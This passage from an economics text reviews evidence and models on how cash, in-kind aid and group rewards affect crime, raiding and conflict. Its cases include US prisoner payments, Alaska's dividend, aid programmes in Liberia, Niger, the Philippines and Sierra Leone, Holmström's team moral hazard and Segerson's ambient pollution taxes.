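Each removal from SSI saved the government about $49,000 through lower benefits and medical costs and higher tax revenue, but added about $41,000 in spending on police, courts and prisons. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith estimate the harm to victims at another $85,600. Much of the money SSI pays goes to people who would never have committed a crime, but in this case preventing crimes saved enough to offset most of the program's cost.

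### Payments to released prisoners

People leaving prison often have almost no money, so need should matter a great deal to them. In 1972 the US Department of Labor began an experiment in Baltimore called LIFE, which offered some released prisoners up to $60 a week for 13 weeks. The 432 participants were all men at high risk of committing theft. In *Transitional Aid for Released Prisoners*, Mallar and Thornton found that those who received money had significantly fewer arrests for theft over the following year, while help finding a job made no significant difference.

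*Money, Work, and Crime* (Rossi, Berk and Lenihan, 1980) describes a larger version that the department then tried in Texas and Georgia. The department randomly assigned about 4,000 people leaving prison in 1976 to be eligible for 13 or 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, to receive help finding work, or to receive neither. The benefits did not reduce arrests overall, but they made people work considerably less.

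Rossi and colleagues argue that two effects cancelled each other out. The money reduced the need to commit crimes, but it also discouraged people from working, and unemployment led to more arrests. Some participants lost a dollar of benefit for every dollar they earned, which left them little reason to take a low-paid job, while others lost only 25 cents.

*Crime and Poverty* (Berk, Lenihan and Rossi, 1980) estimated the two effects separately and found both, for property crimes and for other crimes. The evidence for two separate effects is weaker than the evidence for the overall result, because the experiment assigned benefits at random but not unemployment, and the people who stopped working may have been more likely to offend anyway. A researcher who expected benefits to reduce crime might also be too ready to believe that something had hidden the reduction.

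The theory behind the explanation is at least coherent. Myers, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Unemployment Insurance in Reducing Recidivism*, sets out a simple model in which people compare the return on crime with what they can expect from looking for legitimate work. If the wage is w, the chance of unemployment is u and the benefit is I, that expectation is

(1 − u)w + uI.

A higher unemployment benefit raises the income people can expect from the legitimate job market, but it lowers that income if it makes them more likely to be unemployed. Suppose the wage is 100 and the chance of unemployment is 0.3, so that someone without benefits can expect 70. A benefit of 60 would raise this to 88 if it did not affect employment. For expected income to fall below 70, the benefit would have to push the chance of unemployment above 0.75. Lost wages alone would explain the results only if benefits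 had a very large effect on employment. Being out of work may also lead to crime in other ways, such as by leaving people with more free time. The model also assumes that people receive the benefit only if they stay in the legitimate job market, but in practice some could both claim it and steal.

The Baltimore experiment may have had better results because its participants lost little or nothing from their payments when they found work. But the experiments differed in other ways. Researchers made the payments in Baltimore, while prison or employment officials made them in Texas and Georgia. The Baltimore participants were also all repeat offenders with no history of drug use, whereas the later experiment included women and first offenders.

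Myers suspects that the Baltimore result was weaker than it seemed. After adding wages and past punishments to the analysis, Myers found only weak evidence that the payments reduced arrests over the year, and the estimated effect varied erratically from month to month. However, random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, so leaving out wages should not have biased the original comparison. Adding wages could even introduce a bias, because the payments can affect how much people work and an arrest can make them lose their job. Myers recognised the second problem and estimated another model to address it. The Baltimore finding is probably still the best evidence that cash alone can reduce theft by released prisoners, but the experiment was small and a much larger one failed to reproduce its result.

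Later research on public assistance has been more favourable. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith cite a 2017 study by Yang, which found less reoffending among former offenders eligible for assistance. They also cite Andersen, Dustmann and Landersø, who found more crime among refugees in Denmark who received lower welfare payments.

### A payment to everyone in Alaska

Alaska's annual dividend comes closer to an untargeted benefit than payments that shrink when people work. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a share of the earnings from its oil-financed investment fund, whatever their income. *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020) used the timing of these payments to estimate their effect on crime, based on daily police reports from Anchorage between 2000 and 2016, when the dividend averaged $1,600.

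Property crime fell by 8% in the four weeks after the payment, as expected if people with money have less need to steal. Incidents involving alcohol or drugs rose by 14% on the first day and by 10% over the four weeks, while violent crime did not change. These effects are small over a whole year. *PFD study shows little impact on crime* (2019), a summary by the economists' institute, ISER, puts them at 0.61% less property crime and 1.05% more substance abuse.

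The fall in property crime is hard to attribute to greater wealth in the usual sense. Alaskans know the dividend is coming, so those who can save or borrow are no richer on the day it arrives than they were the week before. The fall probably came from people who were short of cash. This comparison measures only what changes when the money arrives, so it would not detect whether the dividend also reduces theft during the rest of the year by making people feel more secure.

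ISER also reports that property crime fell by about as much in years with small dividends as in years with large ones, while substance abuse rose more when the dividend was larger. If a modest sum covers people's most urgent needs, a larger one may do little more to prevent theft. Smaller, more frequent payments might then prevent more theft for the same money, and leave people with less to spend on drink and drugs at any one time.

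The dividend does not seem to keep people out of work. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* compares Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and finds no effect on employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Alaskans keep the whole dividend when they take a job, unlike the former prisoners in Texas and Georgia, and their spending may create jobs for others. But these are statewide averages, which could stay the same even if the few people most likely to steal responded very differently.

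## Benefits that reward legitimate work and benefits that can be seized

Alaska pays the same dividend to a resident who works full time and to one who spends the week breaking into cars. If the state instead gave every resident a set of carpentry tools, they would be worth most to people who used them for carpentry. A thief could sell the tools, though probably for less than a carpenter could earn with them.

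The opportunity cost of an uncooperative act is the legitimate gains the agent gives up by spending time on it. Tools, training and wage subsidies raise this cost. The giver does not need to know who steals, because people who spend time stealing have less time to use the benefit.

Other benefits make uncooperative acts more profitable. Raiders can steal cash, food and livestock from the people who receive them, and armed groups can tax the recipients or use what they take to buy weapons. This added temptation to seize benefits is the prize effect. Many benefits have both effects. For example, giving a farmer a cow makes farming more rewarding but also gives the neighbours more reason to raid.

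### Dividing a week between farming and raiding

A hypothetical young man has six days a week to divide between farming, which earns him 10 a day, and raiding nearby villages. His first day of raiding brings in 18, after allowing for the danger. Further days bring in 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2, because he raids the easiest targets first. He keeps raiding as long as another day of it brings in more than a day of farming, so he raids for three days and farms for three. He makes 43 from raiding and 30 from farming, for a total of 73.

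Farming all week would earn him 60, so his gap is 13. Now an aid agency gives everyone in the district tools that raise farm earnings to 12 a day. Farming all week would then earn him 72, and his best mixture of farming and raiding would earn him 80. The tools add 12 to his best cooperative option and 7 to his best uncooperative one, a relative gain of 5. That is too little to make him give up raiding, but he cuts it from three days to two. He would stop raiding altogether only if a day of farming earned at least 18, as much as his most profitable day of raiding.

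| What the agency provides | Earnings from a day of farming | Days spent raiding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 |
| A cash gift of 12 a week to the young man | 10 | 3 |
| Tools for everyone | 12 | 2 |
| Aid to the villages he raids, making each raid 30% more profitable | 10 | 4 |
| Both the tools and the village aid | 12 | 3 |

The cash gift is worth as much as the tools to someone who farms all week, but he receives it however he spends his time, so it doesn't change how he divides his week unless it makes him care less about money. The village aid increases raiding although he receives none of it. When the agency provides both the tools and the aid, their effects cancel out. If farm earnings and loot rose by the same percentage, he would always divide his week as before.

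### Why a richer country can have more raiders

Economic growth tends to increase both wages and the wealth available to steal. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, worked out which effect is larger when people can move freely between work and theft. Their model has two industries, one using more capital per worker than the other. Workers can also leave both industries and live by seizing other people's income, as thieves or as guerrillas who tax a territory.

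Let L be the number of workers, of whom LA are raiders, and K the amount of capital. The wage is w and each unit of capital earns r. Raiders seize a share A(LA) of everyone's income and divide it equally. The share grows with the number of raiders, but ever more slowly, because they get in each other's way. People move between work and raiding until both pay the same:

A(LA)/LA × [rK + w(L − LA)] = [1 − A(LA)]w.

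The left-hand side is one raider's portion of the loot, and the right-hand side is what a worker has left after the raiders have taken their share. The equation simplifies to

A(LA)/LA = w/(rK + wL).

If w and r both double, the right-hand side stays the same. The number of raiders therefore depends on how much capital earns relative to labour, not on how rich the country is.

In one of their examples, there are 100 workers and 100 units of capital, and the raiders' share is LA/(150 + LA). The condition then becomes LA = 100 × (r/w) − 50. If a unit of capital earns 60% as much as a worker, 10 of the 100 workers are raiders. If the world price of the capital-intensive product, such as oil, then rises by 10%, the example's production functions imply that the return on capital rises by 21% and wages fall by 9%. The number of raiders triples to 30.

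Wages fall because the oil industry expands by drawing capital and workers out of the other industry, which releases more workers for each unit of capital than the oil industry uses. A higher price for the labour-intensive product would raise wages and reduce raiding. These results hold as long as raiding uses more labour relative to capital than the economy as a whole does.

Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite evidence from Colombia, where Dube and Vargas found that conflict increased both when the price of coffee fell and when the price of oil rose. Coffee growing employs many more people than oil production for the capital it uses. Poverty alone could explain the effect of coffee prices but not that of oil prices. A link between oil and conflict across countries is harder to interpret, because the model also implies that conflict enlarges capital-intensive industries by drawing workers away from other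 industries.

### Subsidising work and handing out cash

The model can also be used to compare a wage subsidy with cash. In the example, a 10% wage subsidy, funded by a tax on capital, reduces the number of raiders by 15. If a unit of capital earns 80% as much as a worker, the number of raiders falls from 30 to 15, and the necessary tax is a little under 11%. Owners of capital lose slightly, keeping 81% of their returns after tax and theft instead of 83%. If capital earns 95% as much as a worker, there would be 45 raiders without the subsidy, and the owners gain very slightly from it because they save more from reduced theft than they pay in tax.

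If the government divided the same tax revenue equally among everyone, raiders included, the number of raiders would not change. This is the equal-gain case for a whole society. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that such redistribution serves no purpose in their model, because only a policy that changes the return on work relative to theft can draw people out of raiding. The wage subsidy works because the government pays it only for work, which requires knowing who is working but not who raids.

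Cash from abroad would do harm by drawing people from work into raiding. Suppose that capital again earns 60% as much as a worker and that foreign donors give the country's people cash worth ten workers' wages in total, divided equally. Raiders can seize this cash as easily as any other income. The number of raiders then rises from 10 to 20, and because the ten new raiders no longer produce anything, the country loses as much output as it gained in aid. The loss need not equal the aid in other cases, but in the model, any aid that raiders can seize in this way will increase raiding if it leaves wages unchanged.

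People in the model care only about income, so nobody fights for a cause. The model therefore applies better to bandits and poorly paid recruits than to their commanders, who matter a great deal in the evidence on aid.

### Former fighters in Liberia

*Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) provides the clearest evidence for the opportunity-cost effect. It reports a field experiment in Liberia with former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered the men agricultural training, counselling and capital inputs for farming.

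Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who accepted the offer were farming more, earning more from farming and spending fewer hours on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. Training without the capital inputs seems to have achieved little, perhaps because men who knew how to farm but lacked the means to start had no better alternative to mining than before.

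The programme made farming more valuable and added little or nothing to the value of mining, so opportunity cost predicts the main result. Governments and aid agencies were already running such programmes expecting them to work this way, so nobody devised the explanation to fit the data. Counselling may also have contributed, but its effect would have to depend on capital to explain why training alone had weak results.

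Some of the men did not receive their capital inputs and expected a later cash transfer instead. They reduced their illicit and mercenary activities the most. Opportunity cost in the narrow sense cannot explain this, because cash they would get however they spent their time does not make farming more profitable than mining.

The men may have expected to miss the payment if they were away at a mine or a war when it came. The promised transfer would then have worked like a salary that cheats are more likely to lose, whereas men who already had their supplies had no such payment to wait for. Blattman and Annan conclude that future or ongoing incentives have the strongest effect. However, the comparison would be misleading if the men still waiting differed from the others in some other way.

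Premand and Rohner (2023), in *Cash and Conflict*, point out that trials like this one rely on self-reports. Men who have accepted help from a programme may play down their illegal work, which could exaggerate the overall effect. Men still hoping for money had the strongest reason to give the answers they thought the programme wanted.

Other work programmes have had mixed results. Premand and Rohner describe research by Fetzer on India's rural employment scheme, the one officials in Orissa stole from. Once the scheme was in place, falls in productivity no longer led to more conflict. This fits the theory well, since guaranteed work means that people would still give up wages by fighting in a bad year. But Bertrand and colleagues found that a public works programme in Côte d'Ivoire had no effect on criminal behaviour.

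### Cash payments in Niger

In Niger, most of the attackers were not recipients of the benefit. Between 2012 and 2019 the government paid about 100,000 poor rural households 10,000 CFA francs a month (roughly $16, or about 11% of their consumption) for two years. The recipient was an adult woman, usually the household head's first wife. Officials chose the villages by public lottery within each district, so Premand and Rohner could compare 1,190 villages that received payments with nearby villages that did not, 3,891 villages in all.

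They measured violence with a database of media and NGO reports, counting a village as affected if it was the nearest to a severe incident. Less than 1% of villages were affected in any given year. The payments raised the likelihood of being affected by 0.63 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The likelihood of a severe incident within 10 km rose by about a quarter, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

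| Type of severe incident | Change in likelihood (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.63 |
| Involving terrorist groups | +0.41 |
| Terrorism involving foreign groups | +0.34 |
| Terrorism involving domestic groups | +0.07, could be chance |
| Not involving terrorist groups | +0.22, could be chance |

The increase came mainly from foreign groups such as Boko Haram, which is based in Nigeria. It appeared in the second year of payments and disappeared once they ended. The programme does not seem to have drawn attacks away from neighbouring villages, since control villages close to it had no less violence than those farther away.

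A second database, which records fewer incidents, gave an estimate in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. The evidence that payments did not bring peace is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused attacks.

The programme did not make peaceful work more rewarding for fighters from Nigeria, but it may have made attacks more rewarding. The opportunity-cost effect had little chance to work, because few of the people committing violence in Niger were villagers who could have been farming instead. Premand and Rohner suggest that similar payments might work better where conflict is home-grown. Their survey of about 3,500 households found no change in disputes involving villagers, but it covered only the programme's first phase, before most of the jihadist attacks.

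It is less clear what the attackers wanted. They may have come for the money, but Premand and Rohner found no reports of attackers taking cash or assets. The timing is also some evidence against looting. Households in the programme still had more livestock and other assets after the payments stopped, so looters would have had a reason to keep coming. Jihadist groups, which had attacked schools and health centres elsewhere in the country, may instead have wanted to sabotage a programme that made the government look good. The data fit both explanations and cannot distinguish between them.

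### Attacks on aid in the Philippines

The timing of attacks is more revealing in the Philippines. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) studied KALAHI-CIDSS, the country's main anti-poverty programme from 2003 to 2008, which the World Bank financed with $180 million. The programme gave municipalities grants for small infrastructure projects that villagers proposed and chose. The average grant was about $150,000, or 15% of a municipality's annual budget, and most municipalities went through the process three times.

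Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province were eligible. Crost and colleagues compared those that just qualified with those that just missed out, using the army's own records of more than 21,000 incidents between 2002 and 2009. Those that just qualified suffered many more casualties than those that just missed out while the programme lasted, but no more before or afterwards. Insurgents started most of the additional incidents, and government forces suffered most of the casualties.

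Much of the violence came in the six months before the programme officially began, when officials were explaining it to residents and there was no grant money to steal yet. Insurgents might still have been fighting for control of places where they expected money to arrive, as in several economic models in which a bigger prize makes fighting more worthwhile. But programme managers told Crost and colleagues that some groups had used violence to frighten people out of taking part, which a group hoping to steal the grant would hardly do. Crost and colleagues left both explanations open in 2012, but in the published version of *Aid Under Fire* (2014) they favoured the view that insurgents were trying to sabotage the programme.

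Sabotage differs from the prize effect because the aid makes restraint worse for the insurgents instead of making attacks more rewarding. Suppose a successful project would reduce a rebel group's payoff by 6 through lost support, and an attack has a two-in-three chance of preventing the project. The project then lowers the value of restraint by 6 and the average value of attacking by only 2. The relative gain is −4, even though the group takes none of the money.

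The more a project improves life for young men who might otherwise join a rebel group, therefore, the more reason the group's leaders may have to stop it. The Liberian programme offered farming to individual men and did not threaten the plans of an active insurgent organisation.

A later randomised trial in the Philippines complicates this account. It gave families cash for vaccinating their children and sending them to school, and Premand and Rohner report that it reduced conflict. Insurgents may find it harder to disrupt payments to individual families than to stop a public building project. But the programme in Niger also paid individual families, and Weintraub found that killings increased under a similar programme in Colombia, although that programme was not randomised.

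Security may explain some of the differences. Premand and Rohner cite Sexton's finding that aid intended to weaken an insurgency succeeded only in areas the government already controlled. Berman and colleagues likewise found that public services reduced insurgency more where the government could keep people safe. Looters and saboteurs both have less to gain from a benefit that soldiers can protect. In an interview published by CISAC, Stanford's security research centre, Felter said the lesson was to plan for unintended consequences rather than stop aid.

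### When the legitimate work is the problem

Raising the return on legitimate work backfires if the giver wants people to do less of that work. The managers of the Gola Rainforest National Park in Sierra Leone wanted nearby villagers to preserve the forest outside its boundary, but thought it impractical to pay them only if they did. In 2011 they gave vouchers to 69 randomly chosen villages and none to 22 others. The vouchers were worth about $15 per household, or nine days' wages for an unskilled worker, and could be exchanged for food, tools, building materials and other goods. The park's partners described them as a gesture of goodwill to promote sustainable forest management, and attached no conditions.

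In *Unconditional Transfers and Tropical Forest Conservation*, Wilebore, Voors and colleagues compared satellite images taken before the payments and about a year and a half after. Clouds hid 12 of the villages. Among the rest, villages with vouchers had cleared about 19 hectares more than those without, or 3.5% of an average village's land. Nearly all of the extra clearing was in scrub and young forest that farmers had cleared before and left to recover. The vouchers did not affect the clearing of mature forest. The comparison includes only 17 villages without vouchers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

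Farmers in the area are short of labour, especially when clearing land. About 29% of recipients said they had converted more land because of the vouchers, and most of those who farmed more said they had used additional labour. Wilebore and colleagues calculate that the vouchers in an average village were worth up to 360 days of labour, and that clearing 19 hectares takes about 190 days. But the vouchers could be spent on goods but not labour, and they arrived after that year's clearing. Households would have had to carry the value over to the next season, perhaps by planting more rice and using the larger harvest to pay workers.

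The vouchers made it easier to clear land, which was the uncooperative option from the park's point of view. This explanation is plausible, but Wilebore and colleagues did not design the trial to test it. Before the trial, they saw reasons why vouchers might either increase or reduce clearing. Villagers could have cleared less because they bought fertiliser and needed less land, chose to work less, or returned the park's goodwill. Goodwill might also explain why they spared the mature forest, though felling large trees with a machete is hard enough to discourage most people.

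How villagers receive aid may also affect how they use it. Bulte and colleagues found such an effect in *The Impact of Earned and Windfall Cash Transfers on Livelihoods and Conservation*, after offering aid to 91 communities in Sierra Leone as a windfall, through chiefs or in return for work.

In Mexico, Alix-Garcia and colleagues found that an anti-poverty programme increased deforestation because families with more money ate more meat and drank more milk, which take more land to produce. The people who cleared the land were not necessarily the ones who received the payments.

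Two other projects had better results. In Uganda, Jayachandran and colleagues ran a trial that paid people specifically for conserving forest, and it reduced deforestation. A larger project later began in the Gola area under REDD+, an international approach that funds forest protection to reduce carbon emissions. *Evaluating the impacts of a large-scale voluntary REDD+ project in Sierra Leone* compares the change in deforestation after the project began with the trend in other communities. The project slowed deforestation by 30% over its first five years.

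The project did not change people's attitudes to conservation or make them better off overall, so gratitude and wealth are unlikely explanations. It may have made other sources of income more valuable and drawn labour away from farming that depends on clearing forest. If so, the opportunity-cost effect helped the park this time, because people had more rewarding work than clearing land. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and the project was not randomised.

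### Paying people who might cause trouble

Farmers near Gola might also have cleared land in the hope that someone would later pay them to stop. Wilebore and colleagues raise this possibility, citing work by Harstad on how people prepare for negotiations. The villagers had some reason to hope for payment, because communities within a mile of the park already received compensation for the restrictions on them, and the park's managers were considering conservation payments farther out. But the villagers themselves cited labour and seed as their reasons. They might not have admitted to a bargaining strategy, but the results can be explained without one.

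Making a threat is worthwhile if it raises the expected payment by more than the threat costs. Suppose a government pays 20 to groups it considers dangerous, and a group can raise its chance of being paid from 0.1 to 0.5 by spending 5 on weapons and parades. The spending raises its expected payment by 8. If the government instead pays every group 20, or chooses groups by lottery, the spending gains the group nothing. This is an advantage of untargeted benefits over payments meant only for likely troublemakers.

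The advantage disappears if the government pays everyone more when it is more worried. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich pay the poor only when revolution threatens, so the poor as a whole would gain from seeming dangerous more often.

Programmes like the one in Liberia carry a greater risk because they offer help to people who are already breaking the law. The first such programme cannot encourage lawbreaking among people who did not expect it, but if governments repeat it, young men may learn that a few months in an illegal mine can get them training and farm supplies. A government could avoid this by offering the same help to all poor young men in the district, but that would cost more. None of these trials measured whether people became more troublesome to qualify, so the size of the problem is unknown.

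The violence in Niger and the Philippines does not seem to be an example of it, because Niger chose villages by lottery and the Philippines by a poverty ranking, so no group could attract payments to a place by attacking it. An armed group could still demand a share of aid that was already on its way. In an earlier version of *Aid Under Fire* (2010), Crost and Johnston model this as a bargain between a government and insurgents. They predict that aid will increase violence if the government can neither protect a project nor credibly promise to honour a deal made before the project starts. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, insurgents who expect to be weaker later have little reason to trust such a promise.

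A giver might try to discourage attacks by announcing that any violence will end the aid. This would deter people who want the aid to continue, whether to use it or to steal it. But it would encourage a group that wants the programme to fail, because one successful attack would end it. In the Philippines, the agency in charge dropped several eligible municipalities from the programme because it feared for the safety of its staff. This may well have protected the staff, but it also gave any insurgents who opposed the programme what they wanted.

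## Rewards paid to a whole group for a joint result

If an agency ends aid to a whole district after any attack, everyone's aid depends on what everyone does, and the agency doesn't need to know who was responsible. An employer does much the same by promising a whole team a bonus for finishing a project on time. Members who contribute nothing still get the bonus if the team finishes on time, but they make it less likely that anyone will get it.

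How much less likely is the agent's influence on the outcome, δ. It is the group's chance of success if the agent cooperates minus its chance if the agent does not, given what the other members do. With the cost of effort, e, as the gap, the earlier condition for benefits that cheats receive less often gives the bonus, B, that each member must receive for success:

B ≥ e/δ.

Suppose a team of ten is certain to succeed if everyone works, and each member who shirks lowers the chance of success by 0.1. If effort costs each member 5, each bonus must be at least 5/0.1 = 50, for a total of 500. In a team of a hundred where each shirker lowers the chance by 0.01, each bonus must be at least 500, for a total of 50,000. An employer who could see who worked would need to pay only 5 each, or 500 for all hundred.

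The employer could instead charge each member 50 if the team fails. This gives them the same reason to work, and it costs the employer nothing. But workers can turn down such a contract, and they may not have the money to pay, so charges are more practical for governments than for employers.

### Why a team cannot just share what it produces

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that a team cannot create the right incentives on its own by choosing how to divide its output. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) works through the proof.

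Suppose a firm's ten partners split its output equally, and each can add 20 to that output by making an effort that is as bad for them as losing 5. A partner who makes the effort gets back only 2 of the 20, which is less than the 5 lost. If every partner reasons this way, nobody works and the firm produces nothing, though each would be 15 better off if they all worked.

Dividing the output differently does not help. Nobody can tell who shirked, so deterring all ten partners from shirking requires cutting each partner's pay by at least 5 when output falls by 20. That would cut total pay by at least 50, but a partnership that always pays out exactly what it earns can cut it by only 20.

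Four partners could just sustain cooperation in this example, since 4 × 5 = 20. But when partners can vary their effort by small amounts, even two cannot sustain the efficient level. At that level, the burden of a partner's last bit of work equals the value of what it produces. Each partner would therefore have to lose the full value of the missing output to be deterred from skipping that work, and two such losses add up to more than the missing output.

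The partners can solve this problem if they are willing to give up money when they fall short. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus slightly larger than the cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. The ten partners could each receive 6 if output reaches 200, so a shirker would save 5 but lose 6. But if output comes to 180, the partners will be tempted to share it, and if they expect to do so, the threat of losing the bonus won't deter shirking. They therefore need an outsider who keeps the money when output falls short. Holmström concludes that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output to their members.

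The outsider also has an incentive to make the group fail. An owner who pays ten bonuses of 6 keeps 140 of the 200. If one worker shirks, the owner pays no bonuses and keeps 180, so the owner would gain by secretly paying a worker 2 to shirk. Changing the bonus does not solve this, because bonuses that motivate all ten workers total at least 50, while one worker's shirking costs the owner only 20. It is safer to give the forfeited money to someone who cannot affect the result.

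*Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team can usually share out all its output and still get efficient effort without the outsider, if it can measure enough separate aspects of that output. A shortfall then gives some evidence about who caused it. By the paper's formula, ten people who each make a single choice need only two measures.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes another way to balance the budget, a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when output is low. This can produce efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other budget-balancing contract. It relies on workers who dislike risk, because for them the small chance of being spared does not make up for the likely punishment. Rasmusen also found that with such workers, Holmström's solution of withholding money does not always lead to efficient effort.

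### Charging every farm for the state of the stream

Rain washes fertiliser and pesticides off many farms into the same stream. A regulator can measure what is in the water but cannot tell which farm it came from, and the amount depends on the weather as well as on the farmers. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which became a journal article in 1988, applies Holmström's idea to this problem. Each farm's payment depends on how the total pollution in the stream, x, compares with a target, X:

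payment = t(x − X), plus a fixed penalty k if x is above X.

When pollution is below the target, the payment is negative, which means that the farm receives a subsidy.

The regulator can use either part alone. Segerson's formula sets the penalty k equal to the cost of a little more pollution control divided by the resulting increase in the chance of meeting the target, which is the same ratio as e/δ.

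Suppose the tax applies to ten farms that drain into the stream, and each kilogram of pollutant does damage worth 3. The regulator sets t at 3 for every farm. A farm that releases another kilogram then pays for all the damage, instead of the 0.30 it would pay if the ten farms split the bill. This removes the reason to free-ride, but all ten farms pay 3, so the regulator collects 30 for damage worth 3. If pollution is 100 kilograms below the target, the regulator owes the farms 3,000 for a gain to society of 300.

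Those subsidies also give the farms a reason to collude. A farm acting alone will spend up to 3 to keep a kilogram out of the stream, which is what society would want. If the ten farms agree to act together, each kilogram they prevent earns them 30 in total, so they will spend up to 30 to avoid damage worth 3.

A penalty without a tax or subsidy requires no government spending. Segerson suggests combining the two, with a low tax and subsidy rate t to limit subsidies and a penalty k large enough to make up for the weaker incentive. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Pollution Control Policy* (Athanassoglou, 2009) describes payments based on the difference between actual and desired pollution, set so that nobody pays or receives anything if everyone responds as intended.

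Segerson's scheme lets farmers choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution. It also gives them a reason to hold off spraying when they expect rain, which a tax on soil loss might not do. But to set t and k correctly, the regulator has to know each farm's costs, the damage the pollution does, and how each farm's efforts affect the stream, and knowing all that would already solve much of the original problem.

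Careful farmers can also fairly complain that they pay when their neighbours pollute or a storm strikes, and that careless farmers collect the same subsidy as they do in a dry year. Segerson concedes that neither a plain tax nor a plain penalty can compensate farms that do more than their share, and proposes giving those farms different rates. That works only if the regulator knows in advance which farms they will be.

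### How much influence each member can have

In Holmström's partnership, everyone loses the bonus if even one partner shirks. Each partner therefore has an influence of 1, and a bonus of 6 would work as well for a thousand partners as for ten. This requires output to be a perfectly reliable sign of effort. If luck also affects output, each partner's influence falls as the group grows.

Suppose each worker's part of a job goes well 90% of the time with effort and 50% of the time without it. The employer sees only the finished job and pays everyone a bonus if it meets some standard. If every part has to go well, a worker's effort affects the bonus only when all the other parts have gone well. With ten workers, the chance of that is 39% if the others make an effort. Each worker's effort then raises the chance of the bonus by 0.39 × 0.4, or about 0.155, so the bonus must be about 32 to justify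 effort that costs 5. With a hundred workers, the chance that all the other parts go well is about 1 in 34,000.

A more lenient standard helps only to a limited extent. The result is either success or failure, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4, and each worker's luck accounts for a separate share of that variance. In this example, the squares of the workers' influences therefore add up to at most about 0.44, whatever standard the employer chooses. If n workers have equal influence, each has at most 0.67/√n.

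| Number of workers | Bonus needed if every part must go well | Lowest bonus that could work under any standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 24 |
| 100 | about 424,000 | 75 |
| 10,000 | a number with over 450 digits | 750 |

The last column assumes that all workers have the same influence. An employer could concentrate influence on a few of them, but at most 44 can have an influence of 0.1 or more, whether the team has 50 members or 50,000. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky proved more generally in 2000 that when individual behaviour is noisy, the number of people whose influence exceeds a given level has a limit that does not depend on group size. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite had reached a related conclusion in 1990, that large groups may fail to fund public goods that would benefit everyone. If only you know what a new bridge is worth to you, and what you say will hardly affect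 whether it is built, you may as well say that it is worth little and leave others to pay.

A huge bonus can cost little on average, because the employer pays it only when the team succeeds. A hundred workers who must all get their parts right will do so about once in 38,000 attempts, so the bonus of 424,000 each costs an average of 11.25 per worker. The employer would pay the same on average if it could see how each part went and reward each worker separately. But for the group bonus to work, the workers must believe that the employer can and will pay them 42 million in total, and they must care only about their average pay. Low influence is therefore a serious problem because workers may doubt the promise or be averse to the risk.

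A tax like Segerson's avoids the dilution, because an extra kilogram costs a farm 3 however many neighbours it has. But each farm's risk grows with the number of farms. If a storm washes one extra kilogram off each of a thousand farms, each farm owes another 3,000.

This suggests that joint rewards work better in small groups. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) give a different argument for this in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*. They show that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output, and find support for this in American survey data on workers.

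### What members expect of one another

A worker's influence can also depend on what the others do. In the team of ten whose parts must all go well, a bonus of 35 is enough to make a worker try if the other nine are trying. If one of them shirks, everyone else's influence falls to about 0.086 and the necessary bonus rises to 58. If all nine shirk, the necessary bonus is 6,400. A bonus of 35 can therefore lead to everyone working or nobody working, depending on what the workers expect each other to do.

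Ambient pollution taxes, which depend on the overall state of the water, can have the same problem. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a policy that leaves polluters to act voluntarily under the threat of such a tax. They found that whether the cheapest way of meeting the goal is the only equilibrium depends on how the government designs the tax and whether it can apply it retroactively. The same holds if the government threatens to cut subsidies instead.

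A group needs a much smaller bonus if its members can watch each other and enforce an agreement to work. The ten workers in the original example needed 50 each. If they could commit themselves to working, they would compare the whole team's bonus with their total cost of 50, so anything over 5 each would be enough. The giver does not have to see who worked, because the members can. However, a group that can agree to work hard can also agree to fake the result.

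Experiments confirm that expectations affect how groups perform. *Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1994) compared several kinds of group pay in the laboratory and found that a group's performance under one scheme depended on its history under the previous one. We would expect this if groups carry their habits and their opinions of one another from one scheme to the next. An employer who introduces a bonus to a team that has learned to shirk may get less from it than the theory predicts.

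Nalbantian and Schotter also found that schemes based on relative performance did better than those that paid groups for reaching a target. Monitoring individuals could produce high effort, but only if they were likely to be checked, which made monitoring costly.

In Holmström's theory, competition between teams is valuable only for the information it provides. If two teams work in the same weather, for example, comparing them removes some of the luck from the measure of effort. *Team Incentives* (2013), a field experiment inside a firm, suggests that competition also has other effects. Ranking teams against each other reduced average productivity by 14%, while a tournament with a cash prize raised it by 24%. The ranking harmed only the least productive teams and the prize helped only the most productive, perhaps because the other teams saw no chance of winning.

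### Cooperation among strangers

A group can share a reward that no employer or regulator provides. In a market where strangers usually deal honestly, everyone benefits from that honesty, including people who cheated someone the day before, because nobody knows who the cheats are. This benefit can still discourage cheating if a single act of cheating might destroy it.

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows how this could work even when people know only what has happened to them. Members of a community repeatedly meet in random pairs without learning who their partners are. In each meeting, both do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads through the community until cooperation collapses, and the person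 who started it eventually suffers along with the rest.

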